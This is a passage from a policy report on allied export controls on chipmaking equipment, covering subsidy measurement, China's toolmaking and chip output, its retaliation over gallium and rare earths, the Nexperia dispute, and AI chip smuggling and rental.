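The June text of the MATCH Act would let officials keep much of this evidence secret. They could use confidential submissions to two committees of Congress to certify that every ally had adopted matching controls, give their reasons for delaying the deadline, and provide an annual report comparing American and allied controls on each important machine. The committees would have to prevent these submissions from being published.

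The confidentiality clause does not mention the list of allies that have failed to match. The public might therefore learn that Japan had failed, for example, but not why officials thought the Netherlands had passed. Commerce would have to publish new regulations if any ally failed, so the overall result would be hard to hide for long, although the reasoning would stay secret.

Some secrecy is justified. An ally might share its licence decisions only if it trusted Washington not to publish them, and a certificate that praised Dutch licence refusals would give Beijing a list of grievances. Companies also have a legitimate interest in keeping their orders and prices from competitors.

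But officials who want to protect a trade deal could certify an ally that does not qualify, and few people could object. The June text applies an existing provision that exempts export control decisions from most ordinary judicial review. A toolmaker that lost business to a wrongly certified country could hardly challenge the certification in court, even if it learned the reasons for it. The two committees could question officials but would depend on evidence those officials had chosen.

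It seems justified to keep individual licences secret, but not the whole annual comparison, because much of it would describe control lists that governments have already published. The June text's separate report on important equipment and factories is a better model because it may include a classified annex. Officials could likewise publish the tests they applied and each country's result, and put the licences in a classified annex.

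### Why subsidies are hard to count

Subsidies raise a different problem. Governments like to announce factories, so the largest grants are usually public, but much of their support never appears as a payment. Suppose that in one year a government helps a chipmaker in four ways:

- It pays a grant of $500 million.
- It taxes $1 billion of profit at 10% instead of the usual 25%, which saves the company $150 million.
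- A state bank has lent the company $10 billion at 3% when a private bank would have charged 5%. The company saves $200 million in interest.
- A state fund owns $5 billion of its shares and accepts a return of 2% when private investors would demand 10%. That is worth $400 million.

The total is $1.25 billion, but a budget that listed only payments would show $500 million. The other $750 million depends on what would have happened without state support. If a private bank would have charged 4%, the loan subsidy falls by half. The return on shares is harder to judge, because a state fund may earn 2% either because it was generous or because it invested badly. In their slides for the OECD, Sauvage and Steidl (2022) rank below-market equity as the most complex of these forms of support to measure.

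Section 9905 covers tax that a government forgoes, so a partner would have to disclose the $150 million if it accepted the commitment. It might also have to disclose the loan and the shares, depending on how the partners defined "other financial benefits".

### What the OECD found in company accounts

The OECD studies what companies receive rather than relying on governments. In June 2026 it published a database called MAGIC, which covers 525 of the world's largest manufacturing groups in 15 industries from 2005 to 2024. OECD analysts use company accounts to estimate grants, reductions in corporate income tax and the benefit of cheap loans. This method picks up support from cities and provinces as well as national governments.

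The OECD reports that subsidies to chip companies averaged just over 2% of their revenue, but reached nearly 10% for Chinese companies in 2021 and 2022. Subsidies rose in 2024, but chipmakers' sales grew by 30%, so subsidies fell slightly as a share of revenue. The OECD's *Recent trends in semiconductor subsidies* also reports that subsidies have risen relative to revenue in most regions since at least 2020, and that they vary widely between companies.

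The form of support also varies by country. Companies based in Japan, South Korea and the United States benefit mainly from tax concessions, European companies receive more grants, and Chinese companies receive mostly grants and cheap loans. A disclosure rule that covered only grants would therefore reveal more about Europe than about Japan or South Korea.

The database leaves out state investment in shares, which matters a great deal for chips. Chinese companies received 86% of the below-market equity identified in the OECD's earlier study of the chip industry, according to TechNode (2019). The OECD is working on adding these investments, but until it does, its figures probably understate Chinese support more than any other country's.

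Unlisted companies are another gap. The 2019 study covered only 21 chip companies, all publicly listed, because unlisted companies do not have to publish accounts. ChinaTalk's *China's SME Industrial Policy* counts two Chinese companies among them, while Sauvage and Steidl show four. The study could not have captured SiCarrier, a state-owned toolmaker with close ties to Huawei that has since raised $2.8 billion by selling a quarter of one subsidiary, according to the House committee. If private investors would have paid only half as much for that stake, the other $1.4 billion would be a subsidy, but outsiders cannot tell what private investors would have paid.

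Chinese companies are also disclosing less. Many that used to list their government grants one by one now give a single total under "other income". Some large state-owned companies outside the chip industry no longer put their accounts online. Xu notes in *Chinese firms' overseas expansion fuelled by government subsidies* that a Chinese chamber of commerce has questioned the standards behind the OECD's report. The OECD's estimates of cheap loans do depend on its choice of benchmark, so they are open to dispute. Fuller accounts from Chinese companies would be the best way to settle the dispute.

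Another limitation of MAGIC for the Security Fund is that it generally groups companies by headquarters country, even if a different country paid the subsidy. Samsung's American grant for its Texas factories would appear as support for a South Korean company. The database can help an official judge whether Samsung's declared subsidies are plausible, but not whether the South Korean government has disclosed all the subsidies it paid.

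### Estimates of China's state funds

Other researchers add up what governments have announced. Scott Kennedy of CSIS estimated that China spent $142 billion on its chip industry between 2014 and 2023, according to the Tom's Hardware article *China has spent 3.6 times more than the US on chipmaking subsidies*. His figures come from a chart by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association.

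| Government support for chips, 2014–2023 | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| China | 142 |
| South Korea | 55 |
| European Union | 47 |
| United States | 39 |
| Japan | 17.5 |
| Taiwan | 16 |

The period excludes most payments under the American CHIPS Act and all of the third round of China's Big Fund, which began in 2024 with about $47.5 billion.

The House Select Committee's estimates add up to $173 billion, including $48 billion for the third round. Without that round, the total is $125 billion, somewhat below Kennedy's. The two estimates therefore agree fairly well on the scale of Chinese support, though both depend partly on outsiders' guesses about provincial and city spending.

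Neither total measures subsidy exactly. When the Big Fund buys $1 billion of shares, the state owns an asset that may keep its value or make a profit. The subsidy is only the amount by which the state overpaid, or the return it gave up. Fund totals can therefore overstate support, while the OECD's figures omit any support given through share purchases.

### What governments tell each other about subsidies

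Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must report their subsidies by the end of June each year, and many report late. In 2025, 117 members, or 70%, reported nothing, up from 26, or 23%, in 1995, according to the OECD. Some of these are small countries with few officials to do the work. Other members submit incomplete reports or leave out local subsidies, partly because members disagree about what counts as a subsidy.

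The WTO does not automatically penalise members that fail to report their subsidies. If a member thinks another has hidden subsidies, it can report them itself, but only those it has been able to find. The United States did this in 2011 for nearly 200 Chinese programmes.

In December 2022 the United States and the EU agreed to share information about their public support for the chip industry, partly to stop companies from playing the two sides against each other for larger grants. They made the agreement through their Trade and Technology Council, a forum for senior ministers and commissioners, and in April 2024 extended it for three years, to 2027. But the council appears not to have met since President Trump returned to office in 2025, and it is unclear whether officials still exchange the information.

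This arrangement was a weak test of whether each side disclosed its subsidies honestly. Both sides already publish their main chip grants. Officials could learn most from each other about tax breaks and offers still under negotiation, but they shared information voluntarily and in private.

The ITSI Fund has paid for a broader forum, the OECD's Semiconductor Informal Exchange Network. In its first year, the network brought together more than 50 governments and other organisations and promoted openness in chip policy, according to PublicNow (2024). This is one of the few times the State Department has funded something close to section 9905's subsidy commitment. However, participation is informal and does not oblige a government to disclose any particular subsidy.

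### What officials could verify today

Washington could check some parts of an ally's policy now and others only with that ally's help.

| Part | Could Washington check it today? | What a partner could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Items listed | Yes, from published rules | Very little |
| Buyers covered | Partly | Private instructions to companies |
| Licensing policy | Partly | A lenient policy behind neutral wording |
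| Actual decisions | Only if the partner shares them | Approvals, conditions and servicing |
| Enforcement | Poorly, and only with China's consent | Checks that it never made |
| Grants and tax breaks | Mostly, in countries with good company accounts | Local support and special tax deals |
| Cheap loans and state equity | Only as estimates | The true market price |

Checking controls on allied scanners would cost little, so the budget is a smaller problem than access. BIS's request for $151.9 million covers about 330 agents and officers, or roughly $460,000 each. At that rate, a unit of ten people working only on comparing allied lists, reading licence decisions and following up on suspicious sales would cost about $4.6 million a year, less than a tenth of the assumed price of one immersion scanner.

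A partner could not hide large sales of scanners for long, because they would appear in Chinese customs figures and in ASML's revenue from China. American competitors would hear of similar sales of etching or deposition machines. Servicing is far easier to hide. A software update or a video call with an engineer leaves no customs record, and toolmakers rarely disclose service income by customer. Washington would therefore find it hardest to verify the servicing controls that the MATCH Act calls on the Netherlands and Japan to adopt.

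The OECD's work would let officials challenge an implausible subsidy declaration from Japan, South Korea or an EU country, because large companies there publish detailed accounts, but it would not give them an exact figure. A partner could most easily understate its support for loans and share purchases, by arguing that a private investor would have accepted the same terms.

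## Effects on China's chipmaking, allied firms and supply security

Chinese factories bought more from foreign toolmakers after the October 2022 controls. Their purchases from the five largest rose 66% between 2022 and 2024, to $38 billion, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. Since then, China's share of these companies' sales has fallen. Factories in other countries are buying more equipment to make AI chips and memory, and Chinese factories are buying more Chinese machines.

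### Toolmakers' sales to China up to 2026

The table shows how much of each company's revenue came from China. The companies' fiscal years end in different months, and Tokyo Electron's fiscal 2026 ended in March 2026.

| Toolmaker | Earlier share | Later share |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | 36% in 2024 | 29% in 2025; about 20% expected in 2026 |
| Applied Materials | 35% in May–July 2025 | 28% in May–July 2026 |
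| Lam Research | 42% in fiscal 2024 | Over 30% in fiscal 2025 |
| Tokyo Electron | Over 40% in fiscal 2025 | About 35% expected in fiscal 2026 |

The 2024 figures come from the House committee's data. Most of the 2025 figures come from KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*, which republishes an analysis by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. Tokyo Electron's forecast appears in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped*.

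A company's sales to China can hold steady even as China's share of its revenue falls. Applied Materials (2026) reported $2.51 billion in revenue from China for the three months to late July, almost the same as the $2.55 billion a year earlier. Its revenue from the rest of the world grew by 39%, which accounts for nearly all of the fall in China's share.

The five largest Japanese toolmakers' equipment sales to China fell 12% to ¥1.47 trillion in the year to March 2026, the first decline on record, according to TrendForce's *Top Five Japanese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly See 10% China Sales Drop* (2026). Combined sales to China by the three that make wafer-processing machines fell by nearly 20%, while suppliers of testing and packaging equipment did better.

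Most of American companies' chipmaking equipment sales to China don't appear in Chinese customs data as imports from the United States. China imported only about $2 billion of this equipment directly from the United States in 2025, 34% less than in 2024, but Applied Materials, Lam and KLA together earned nearly $19 billion in China in their 2025 fiscal years. Chinese equipment imports reached $5.7 billion from Singapore and $3.4 billion from Malaysia, largely because American companies have expanded their factories in both countries.

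### Did allied companies take American business?

The House committee's best evidence comes from sales to Chinese companies that were already on an American restricted list when they bought the equipment. Between 2022 and 2024, the three American toolmakers' annual sales to these companies fell by 56%, or about $1 billion, to $786 million. Over the same period, ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to them more than tripled, rising by at least $2.8 billion to $4.21 billion.

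Most of that gain probably did not come from American companies. ASML made $2.98 billion of the 2024 sales, and no American company makes a competing scanner. The restricted lists also grew. Washington added the memory maker YMTC to the Entity List in December 2022, so a machine YMTC bought in 2023 counts as a sale to a restricted company, but the same purchase a year earlier might not.

Tokyo Electron, which does compete with the American toolmakers, sold $1.23 billion of equipment to restricted companies in 2024, equal to about 3% of China's spending with the five toolmakers. That is the most it could have taken from American rivals among these buyers that year. It probably took less, because it already had some of these customers in 2022. Smaller Japanese and European toolmakers, which the committee did not investigate, may also have taken some business.

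American companies also sold heavily to Chinese buyers shortly before Washington restricted those buyers. Companies that were on a restricted list by February 2025 accounted for 20% of the worldwide 2024 revenue of two American toolmakers, and 19% of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's. Some American sales continued after a buyer was listed. Between 2021 and 2024, two toolmakers submitted 262 licence applications for sales to SMIC and its affiliates, and BIS approved 149 of them. The committee thinks these sales were very unlikely to have included equipment for advanced chips.

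Allied companies therefore took some American business, but the available figures suggest that it was a small part of the Chinese market. Japanese sales fell after Washington tightened its rules in December 2024, when they should have risen if the main trend had been allied companies replacing American suppliers. Japan's own new controls and the machines Chinese factories had already stockpiled may each explain part of that fall.

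### How the committee's findings compare with CSIS's

CSIS had reached a more cautious conclusion from company accounts and trade records. It found that the three American toolmakers' revenue grew faster in China than elsewhere every year from 2016 to 2024, though the 2024 figures are partly estimated. ASML, Tokyo Electron and Advantest, a Japanese maker of test equipment, also did better in China than elsewhere.

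| | House committee, October 2025 | CSIS |
|---|---|---|
| Main data | Sales by customer, supplied privately by five toolmakers, 2022–2024 | Public accounts and trade records, 2016–2024 |
| Finding on sales | Allied companies gained among restricted buyers while American ones lost | All the leading toolmakers gained in China |
| Main explanation | Allied rules are weaker | Chinese buyers stockpiled before expected controls |
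| Chinese-made share of equipment bought in China, 2023 | 14% | 9.6%, or 15% by another firm's estimate |

These findings are compatible, because an American company can lose SMIC's advanced factory as a customer and still sell more in China if dozens of other factories are expanding. CSIS could not have seen the loss, because companies do not publish their sales by customer. The committee could see it, but three years of data is too little to show how unusual the growth in sales was.

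According to both studies, China was seeking self-sufficiency long before the controls, and advanced factories that can't open in China will mostly open elsewhere. ASML, for example, forecasts its sales from world demand for wafers, with no separate assumption about China.

The committee and CSIS differ most over the harm to American companies. The committee treats lost sales to restricted buyers as a serious disadvantage, while CSIS puts more weight on production that moved abroad. According to CSIS, some Chinese customers now require suppliers to ship from outside the United States and to keep American citizens out of their supply chains. A loosely enforced control can therefore eliminate American jobs without preventing China from getting chipmaking machines.

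### China's output of advanced chips and memory

China still makes only a small share of the world's advanced logic chips. The committee put the share at a low single-digit percentage in 2025 and found that capacity, mostly at SMIC, had grown little since 2020. SMIC has made 7-nanometre chips since at least 2023 by exposing layers several times with immersion scanners.

Neither SMIC nor Huawei publishes its yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, and outside estimates are hard to check. Yield affects capacity as well as cost. If a wafer holds 60 large chips and only 20 work, a factory needs twice as many wafers and twice as much scanner time to produce the same number of working chips as a factory that gets 40 from each wafer. Multiple exposures lower yield because each one is another chance for error. The committee believes SMIC's 7-nanometre production is much less efficient than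 it would be with better machines.

The controls have made advanced production harder but have not stopped it. SMIC, its rival Hua Hong and chipmakers linked to Huawei plan to expand production rapidly at 7 nanometres and possibly 5, according to Nikkei's reporting in KrASIA. If they succeed, the committee's finding of limited growth will soon be out of date.

Chinese companies have done better in memory. CXMT's share of world DRAM sales reached 10% in 2026. The committee had put Chinese companies' share of the memory market at no more than high single digits a year earlier. CXMT and YMTC are both carrying out their largest expansions so far because AI data centres have caused a worldwide memory shortage. They would probably be expanding even without the controls.

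CXMT has also benefited from gaps in the American rules. It stayed off the Entity List and reportedly recalculated the dimensions of its chips so they fell outside the October 2022 limits, according to the Congressional Research Service. YMTC fared worse. CSIS found that American controls had reversed some of China's progress in flash storage, but was unsure how long the setback would last.

### Chinese-made equipment, step by step

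Chinese factories still buy most of their equipment abroad, but the Chinese-made share is rising quickly. Estimates differ because researchers count different companies and types of machine.

| Estimate of the Chinese-made share | Earlier | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, an investment research firm | 16% in 2024 | 21% |
| Yole Group, a market research firm | 8% in 2021 | 23% |
| China Semiconductor Industry Association | 25% in 2024 | 35% |

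The Bernstein figures come from *China Semicap* (Lin and Rasgon, 2026). Yole Group's *China’s semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* forecasts 39% by 2030. The Chinese association's figures appear in *China’s chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment* (van Gerven, 2026). The association has an interest in reporting progress, but all three estimates show strong growth.

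Chinese toolmakers have advanced furthest in etching and deposition. Lin and Rasgon put the toolmakers' share of Chinese purchases at 31% in dry etching and 27% in deposition, while the Chinese association puts both above 40%. CSET found that their worldwide share of deposition equipment rose from 2% to 7% in five years. Naura, China's largest toolmaker, rose from eighth in the world in 2022 to fifth in 2025, according to TrendForce.

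The Chinese toolmaker Naura had revenue of RMB 27.1 billion ($4 billion) in the first nine months of 2025, over four times its revenue for all of 2020. But profit margins at the leading Chinese toolmakers are slipping as they undercut each other's prices. The South Korean newspaper Financial News (2026) reported that Chinese equipment was also threatening the market position of South Korean toolmakers.

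Lithography is the main exception. SMEE, the best-known Chinese scanner maker, has only 4% of the market for i-line machines, an old type that uses 365-nanometre light. By June 2026, customers were testing its immersion scanner for 28-nanometre chips, according to TrendForce. Yuliangsheng, a SiCarrier subsidiary, has reportedly tested another prototype at SMIC. Even if a prototype prints good patterns in a trial, it can still break down too often for a factory that runs day and night.

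ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October 2026 that Chinese scanner makers had made no significant progress and lacked drive, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). He has a reason to reassure investors, but the market shares so far support his claim.

### Stockpiles, spare parts and engineers

Chinese factories bought many machines before they needed them. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM, a Dutch maker of deposition equipment, both expected Chinese purchases to slow because customers were still "digesting" earlier orders. A month later, a Lam executive described similar stockpiling. CSIS concluded that many of the machines had probably not been installed yet.

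Chinese buyers also switched to the scanners they could still get. Their orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for two newer models fell to zero after the Dutch restricted them. China's share of ASML's immersion scanner sales, by unit, rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024. The clearest unintended effect of the controls is probably that China ended up with a large stock of older scanners that can also make 7-nanometre chips.

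The stockpile has made foreign servicing more important. Some experts think the advanced machines would stop working within a year without that servicing, according to ChinaTalk.

That estimate may be too high for routine maintenance. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their service engineers in China, and these engineers could stay and work for the factories directly. Parts are harder to replace. Immersion scanners regularly need new laser components, which usually come from Cymer or Japan's Gigaphoton. The Chinese company RSLaser makes possible substitutes. An executive told Nikkei that Chinese factories have started taking consumable parts from one machine to repair another, which suggests that some parts are already scarce.

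The effect of a servicing ban would depend on the machine. Chinese companies could keep many etching and deposition machines running or replace them with slower Chinese ones. They have no comparable replacement for ASML's scanners, so a ban that covered scanner parts might shut down much of China's advanced production for several years. Nobody outside the factories knows how many spare parts they have stored.

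### Did the controls speed up China's drive for self-sufficiency?

Roger Dassen of ASML expects the MATCH Act to speed up Chinese development of competing technology, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) in the Global Times. Dassen's claim is compatible with Fouquet's remark about a lack of drive, because Chinese factories have little reason to risk production on an unproven Chinese scanner as long as they can buy an NXT:1980i.

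In the state-run China Daily, Ma (2026) similarly credits the controls with spurring progress in materials such as photoresist, in an article titled *External challenges catalyzing semiconductor supply chain self-sufficiency*. A second CSIS paper, *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, also links faster progress to allied controls.

#### Evidence that the drive came first

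Beijing made self-sufficiency in chips an official goal in 2006. Its 2015 roadmap called for Chinese companies to supply half of the equipment for 90- to 32-nanometre chips by 2020, and 30% of the equipment for 20- to 14-nanometre chips by 2025. Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, a year before the main American controls.

CSIS also found that research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. If the controls had set off the boom, one would expect growth to have sped up. But the sample leaves out SMEE and Huawei's equipment companies, which don't publish such figures and may have expanded most in response to the controls.

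China's success in solar panels and electric cars is weaker evidence. CSIS points out that China came to dominate solar manufacturing without American controls to provoke it. But chip machines are far more complex, and Chinese chipmakers were happy to use good foreign suppliers.

#### Evidence that controls added to it

In April 2018 the United States cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, from American chips. Xi Jinping then put much more emphasis on self-reliance, and Beijing told local governments to do everything in their power to support the chip industry. The following year YMTC began removing American equipment and materials from its factories, a project that occupied more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers.

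CSIS notes that no significant American control applied to YMTC at the time. But American controls still influenced the company, because it was reacting to what Washington had done to ZTE and might do next.

Beijing now reportedly requires chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new production lines from Chinese suppliers, and it aims for 70% in older manufacturing processes by 2027. A Chinese factory that would prefer an American etching machine may therefore have to buy a Chinese one. It is unclear whether Beijing would have imposed such a rule without the export controls.

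#### How the numbers can mislead

Most of the increase in the Chinese-made share in 2025 was real growth, although the share can also rise because factories buy fewer foreign machines after a period of stockpiling. Suppose Chinese factories spent $100 on equipment in 2024, with $16 going to Chinese machines to match Bernstein's 16% figure. If they spent the same $16 on Chinese machines the next year, their foreign purchases would have to fall from $84 to about $60 for the Chinese share to reach 21%. Foreign sales did not fall nearly that far in 2025, and Chinese toolmakers' etching sales grew by 37% and their deposition sales by 67%, according to Lin and Rasgon.

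Growth alone doesn't show its cause. A better test would compare machines that allies controlled with similar machines they left alone:

effect of controls = (C₂ − C₁) − (U₂ − U₁)

C is the Chinese-made share of purchases of controlled machines, U is the share for uncontrolled ones, and 1 and 2 stand for before and after the controls. If the share rose from 5% to 20% for controlled machines and from 10% to 19% for uncontrolled ones, the estimated effect would be 6 percentage points.

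This test has problems too. Governments tend to control the machines that are hardest to copy, which would make the effect look too small. Chinese factories may also replace uncontrolled machines because they fear future controls, and Beijing's 50% rule covers both controlled and uncontrolled machines. Purchase records from individual factories would help, particularly if researchers could compare restricted factories with unrestricted ones making the same chips. Internal Chinese documents showing when and why officials first proposed the 50% rule would also help.

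The controls most likely increased demand for Chinese chipmaking machines but also made them harder to build, because most Chinese toolmakers lost access to American parts and experts. The second effect is weaker than it could be because AMEC, one of the largest Chinese toolmakers, kept its validated end-user status until December 2024, and allied companies can still supply many parts. Without factory records, nobody can say with confidence which effect is larger.

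### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

China produces about 98% of the world's newly refined gallium and around 60% of the world's germanium. Chipmakers use gallium compounds in radar, power and communications chips, and germanium goes into fibre optics and infrared lenses. On 3 July 2023, Beijing announced that exporters of either metal would need a licence. The Dutch government had published its controls on immersion scanners three days earlier, and Japan's controls took effect later in July.

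This timing strongly suggests that allied controls were a cause, although Beijing cited national security. The link to American controls is even clearer for China's ban on exports of both metals to the United States, imposed on 3 December 2024, one day after BIS announced its largest set of chip controls in two years. Beijing suspended the ban in November 2025 as part of a trade truce. The Congressional Research Service describes Chinese controls on these metals and on rare-earth magnets as tools of pressure and retaliation against American export controls.

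China's restrictions on gallium and germanium exports seem to have done moderate harm so far. Prices outside China rose sharply and some buyers struggled to get licences, but chip factories did not shut down on a large scale. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete halt to Chinese exports of both metals could reduce American economic output by $3.4 billion, or about 0.01%. Even with a national loss that small, a few companies, such as makers of military radar, could face serious trouble.

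China's rare earth restrictions have caused more disruption, but chip controls were not the main reason for them at first. China began to require licences for seven rare earths and related magnets in April 2025, two days after President Trump announced large tariffs. Allied controls on scanners cannot explain that timing. Ford stopped production at a Chicago plant for a week that May because it could not get enough magnets, and Suzuki stopped making one of its cars in Japan. Chips entered the dispute only after China had introduced the licences, when the United States briefly restricted design software.

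In October 2025, ten days after BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to companies' subsidiaries, Beijing announced that foreign-made goods would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. It would review applications for use in advanced chips case by case. The 0.1% threshold resembles the American de minimis threshold but is far stricter. The rule could have affected ASML, whose scanners contain rare-earth magnets. Beijing suspended it as part of the November truce, before it took full effect.

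China has also taken regulatory action against individual companies. In May 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's memory chips. In September 2025 its competition authority said that Nvidia had broken conditions attached to a takeover in 2020. Those conditions required Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers, but American export controls could force it to stop.

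### The Nexperia dispute

Carmakers use hundreds of Nexperia's simple, cheap chips in each vehicle. The company is based in the Netherlands but owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, and it packages about 70% of its chips in China. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took the power to block management decisions at Nexperia because it feared that the chief executive was moving technology and production capacity out of Europe. A Dutch court then suspended him.

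Beijing responded on 4 October by stopping exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. Carmakers had only weeks of stock and could not quickly approve other suppliers' chips. Honda halted a factory in Mexico and cut production in the United States and Canada. It estimated the shortage would reduce its annual operating profit by about ¥150 billion ($1 billion). China began allowing some exports again in early November, and the Dutch government suspended its order later that month. Nexperia's Dutch and Chinese arms remained in conflict.

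American restrictions contributed to this dispute, though the controls on chipmaking equipment did not cause it. Washington had put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024, and the subsidiary rule of September 2025 would have extended the restrictions to Nexperia. Court documents showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to qualify for an exemption. The Dutch government maintained that it had acted because of the company's poor management, not American pressure.

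Honda's loss was large given how cheap the parts were. Carmakers needed another source of packaged Nexperia chips or a larger stock of them. A factory making 3-nanometre chips in Arizona could not have prevented the loss.

### Growing Chinese capacity in older chips

Chinese companies are also expanding production of older chips, for which they can still buy most of the machines. The House committee blames the lack of restrictions on this equipment. CSIS thinks China would probably have built the capacity anyway, but also that the controls shifted investment from advanced chips to older ones. These explanations are compatible, since the controls restricted investment in advanced chips but left companies largely free to invest in older ones.

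The expansion has made foreign chipmakers wary of investing in older processes, because they expect Chinese overproduction to push prices down. Their customers benefit from lower prices now but could become more dependent on China later. There is no reliable estimate of the total cost, and any estimate would have to subtract what carmakers and appliance makers have saved.

The US government has tried to discourage this dependence through tariffs. In December 2025 it concluded a trade investigation into Chinese chips and announced a tariff that would start at zero and rise in June 2027. Extending export controls to machines that make older chips, as the committee recommends, might slow Chinese expansion more directly. But it would give Beijing another reason to retaliate, and factories outside China would need several years to replace the lost supply.

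### Denial weighed against supply security

Export controls on chipmaking equipment have probably made allied supplies of the most advanced chips more secure. Without the controls, SMIC could have bought better machines, perhaps even EUV scanners if the Dutch had allowed it. With state subsidies, it might then have taken business away from TSMC and Samsung, as Chinese solar panel makers did from foreign rivals. CSIS argues that the controls helped keep America and its allies from depending on China for these chips. The argument is plausible, but it rests on assumptions about what would have happened without the controls, and allied buyers still depend heavily on Taiwan.

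The controls have made the supply of gallium and germanium less secure, at least for now, because they gave Beijing a reason to use its existing dominance in both metals. China might have exploited that dominance in another dispute anyway, as it did with rare earths after the American tariffs. Some buyers have since begun to look for other sources, which could eventually make supply more secure, but new refineries take years to build and China can undercut them on price.

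The effect is less certain for older chips. If the controls diverted Chinese investment into these chips, they increased the dependence that made the Nexperia dispute so disruptive. If China would have built the same factories anyway, the controls made little difference. Better data on Chinese investment plans from before 2022 could reduce the uncertainty, but local governments and chip companies often announced factories that they never built.

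The AI boom makes it hard to judge how export controls affect allied toolmakers. Applied Materials can report record revenue despite flat sales to China because other customers are buying so much. ASML expects China's share of its sales to fall by almost half between 2024 and 2026, but export controls, earlier stockpiling, Chinese competition and growth elsewhere all contribute to that decline. If AI spending slows, allied toolmakers will find it harder to replace Chinese orders and may have less money for research. A downturn would also hurt Chinese toolmakers, but Beijing has shown it is willing to support them through one.

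## What allied controls mean for governing AI chips

Allied controls on chipmaking equipment limit how many AI chips China can make. Developers train the most capable AI models on tens of thousands of AI chips or more, so chip supply partly determines who can build them.

Governments can control chips more easily than the other things AI developers need. People can copy data and algorithms, and engineers can change employers, but a chip is a physical object that officials can count and that can be in only one data centre at a time. Also, only a few companies design advanced AI chips, manufacture them or supply their high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

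A chip count gives only a rough idea of what the owner can do, because good engineering can partly make up for weaker hardware. The Chinese company DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, a chip slowed down to meet the 2022 American export limits, to train a language model that rivalled leading American ones.

### From one scanner to a year's AI chips

Suppose a Chinese factory uses one immersion scanner entirely for 7-nanometre AI chips. If the machine exposes 200 wafers an hour and runs 70% of the time, it makes about 1.2 million exposures a year. At 34 exposures per wafer, that is enough for 36,000 wafers. With 20 working chips on each, the factory gets 720,000 chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C joins two such chips in one processor, so the scanner could support 360,000 processors a year.

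Those processors also need memory. If each takes eight HBM stacks, annual output is:

N = the smaller of (W × G / 2) and (H / 8)

The number of processors the factory can finish depends on the number of wafers, the number of working chips per wafer, and the number of HBM stacks available. It would need 2.9 million stacks for 360,000 processors. With only 1.6 million, it could finish 200,000, and a second scanner would not increase output.

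Different controls therefore affect different parts of the calculation. A servicing ban that cut the scanner's running time to 50% would reduce W by more than a quarter. Restrictions on inspection machines hold down G. The BIS restriction of December 2024 on HBM sales to all of China limits H. According to the Congressional Research Service, Beijing has reportedly pressed Washington to relax that restriction, so memory is probably a bottleneck.

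Outsiders don't know exactly how many AI chips China makes. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. A few months later, Huawei reportedly planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C processors in 2026. Chris McGuire, who favours strict controls, estimated in December 2025 that the total computing power of Huawei's output would be about 5% of Nvidia's that year and 4% in 2026. These figures all predate the latest expansion plans at Chinese factories.

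### Imported, smuggled and rented computing power

Chinese companies also use foreign chips. The table converts each source into Nvidia H200s, assuming that a 910C is 80% as fast and that an H200 costs $30,000. The figures cover different periods, so they cannot be added together.

| Source | Reported quantity | Approximate H200 equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's 910C, plan for 2026 | 600,000 | 480,000 |
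| Licensed Nvidia sales, one quarter of 2026 | $2.4 billion | Up to 80,000 |
| Smuggled chips, 2024 | 140,000 (central estimate) | Up to 140,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | No public count | Unknown |

The figure for licensed sales comes from Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). It covers all of Nvidia's licensed Hopper-generation data-centre products, so the number of chips may be lower. The smuggling estimate comes from a 2025 study by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Their estimates range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips.

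Prosecutors have documented far less than that. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, or about 5,000 chips at the assumed price. A year later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had complied with the controls (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

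Nvidia sells many chips through server builders, distributors and small resellers. Under American rules, it is generally not liable for what a reseller does later unless it knows the reseller intends to divert the chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an alleged smuggling scheme for which prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro in 2026. According to the indictment, the conspirators had already shipped the real servers to China, so they showed inspectors dummies with copied labels and serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a law firm during the inspection.

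Renting chips is the hardest form of access to measure, because no chip crosses a border. A Chinese developer can log in to a data centre in Malaysia and train a model there. In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), Senator Tim Scott cited reports of Chinese developers doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. If they rented 100,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, they would have about as much raw computing power as 230,000 H200s. Dutch and Japanese equipment controls don't prevent this. However, the data centre's owner can cut off a customer, while nobody can switch off a smuggled chip unless it has a mechanism for that.

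### American policy on selling AI chips

#### The tiers of January 2025

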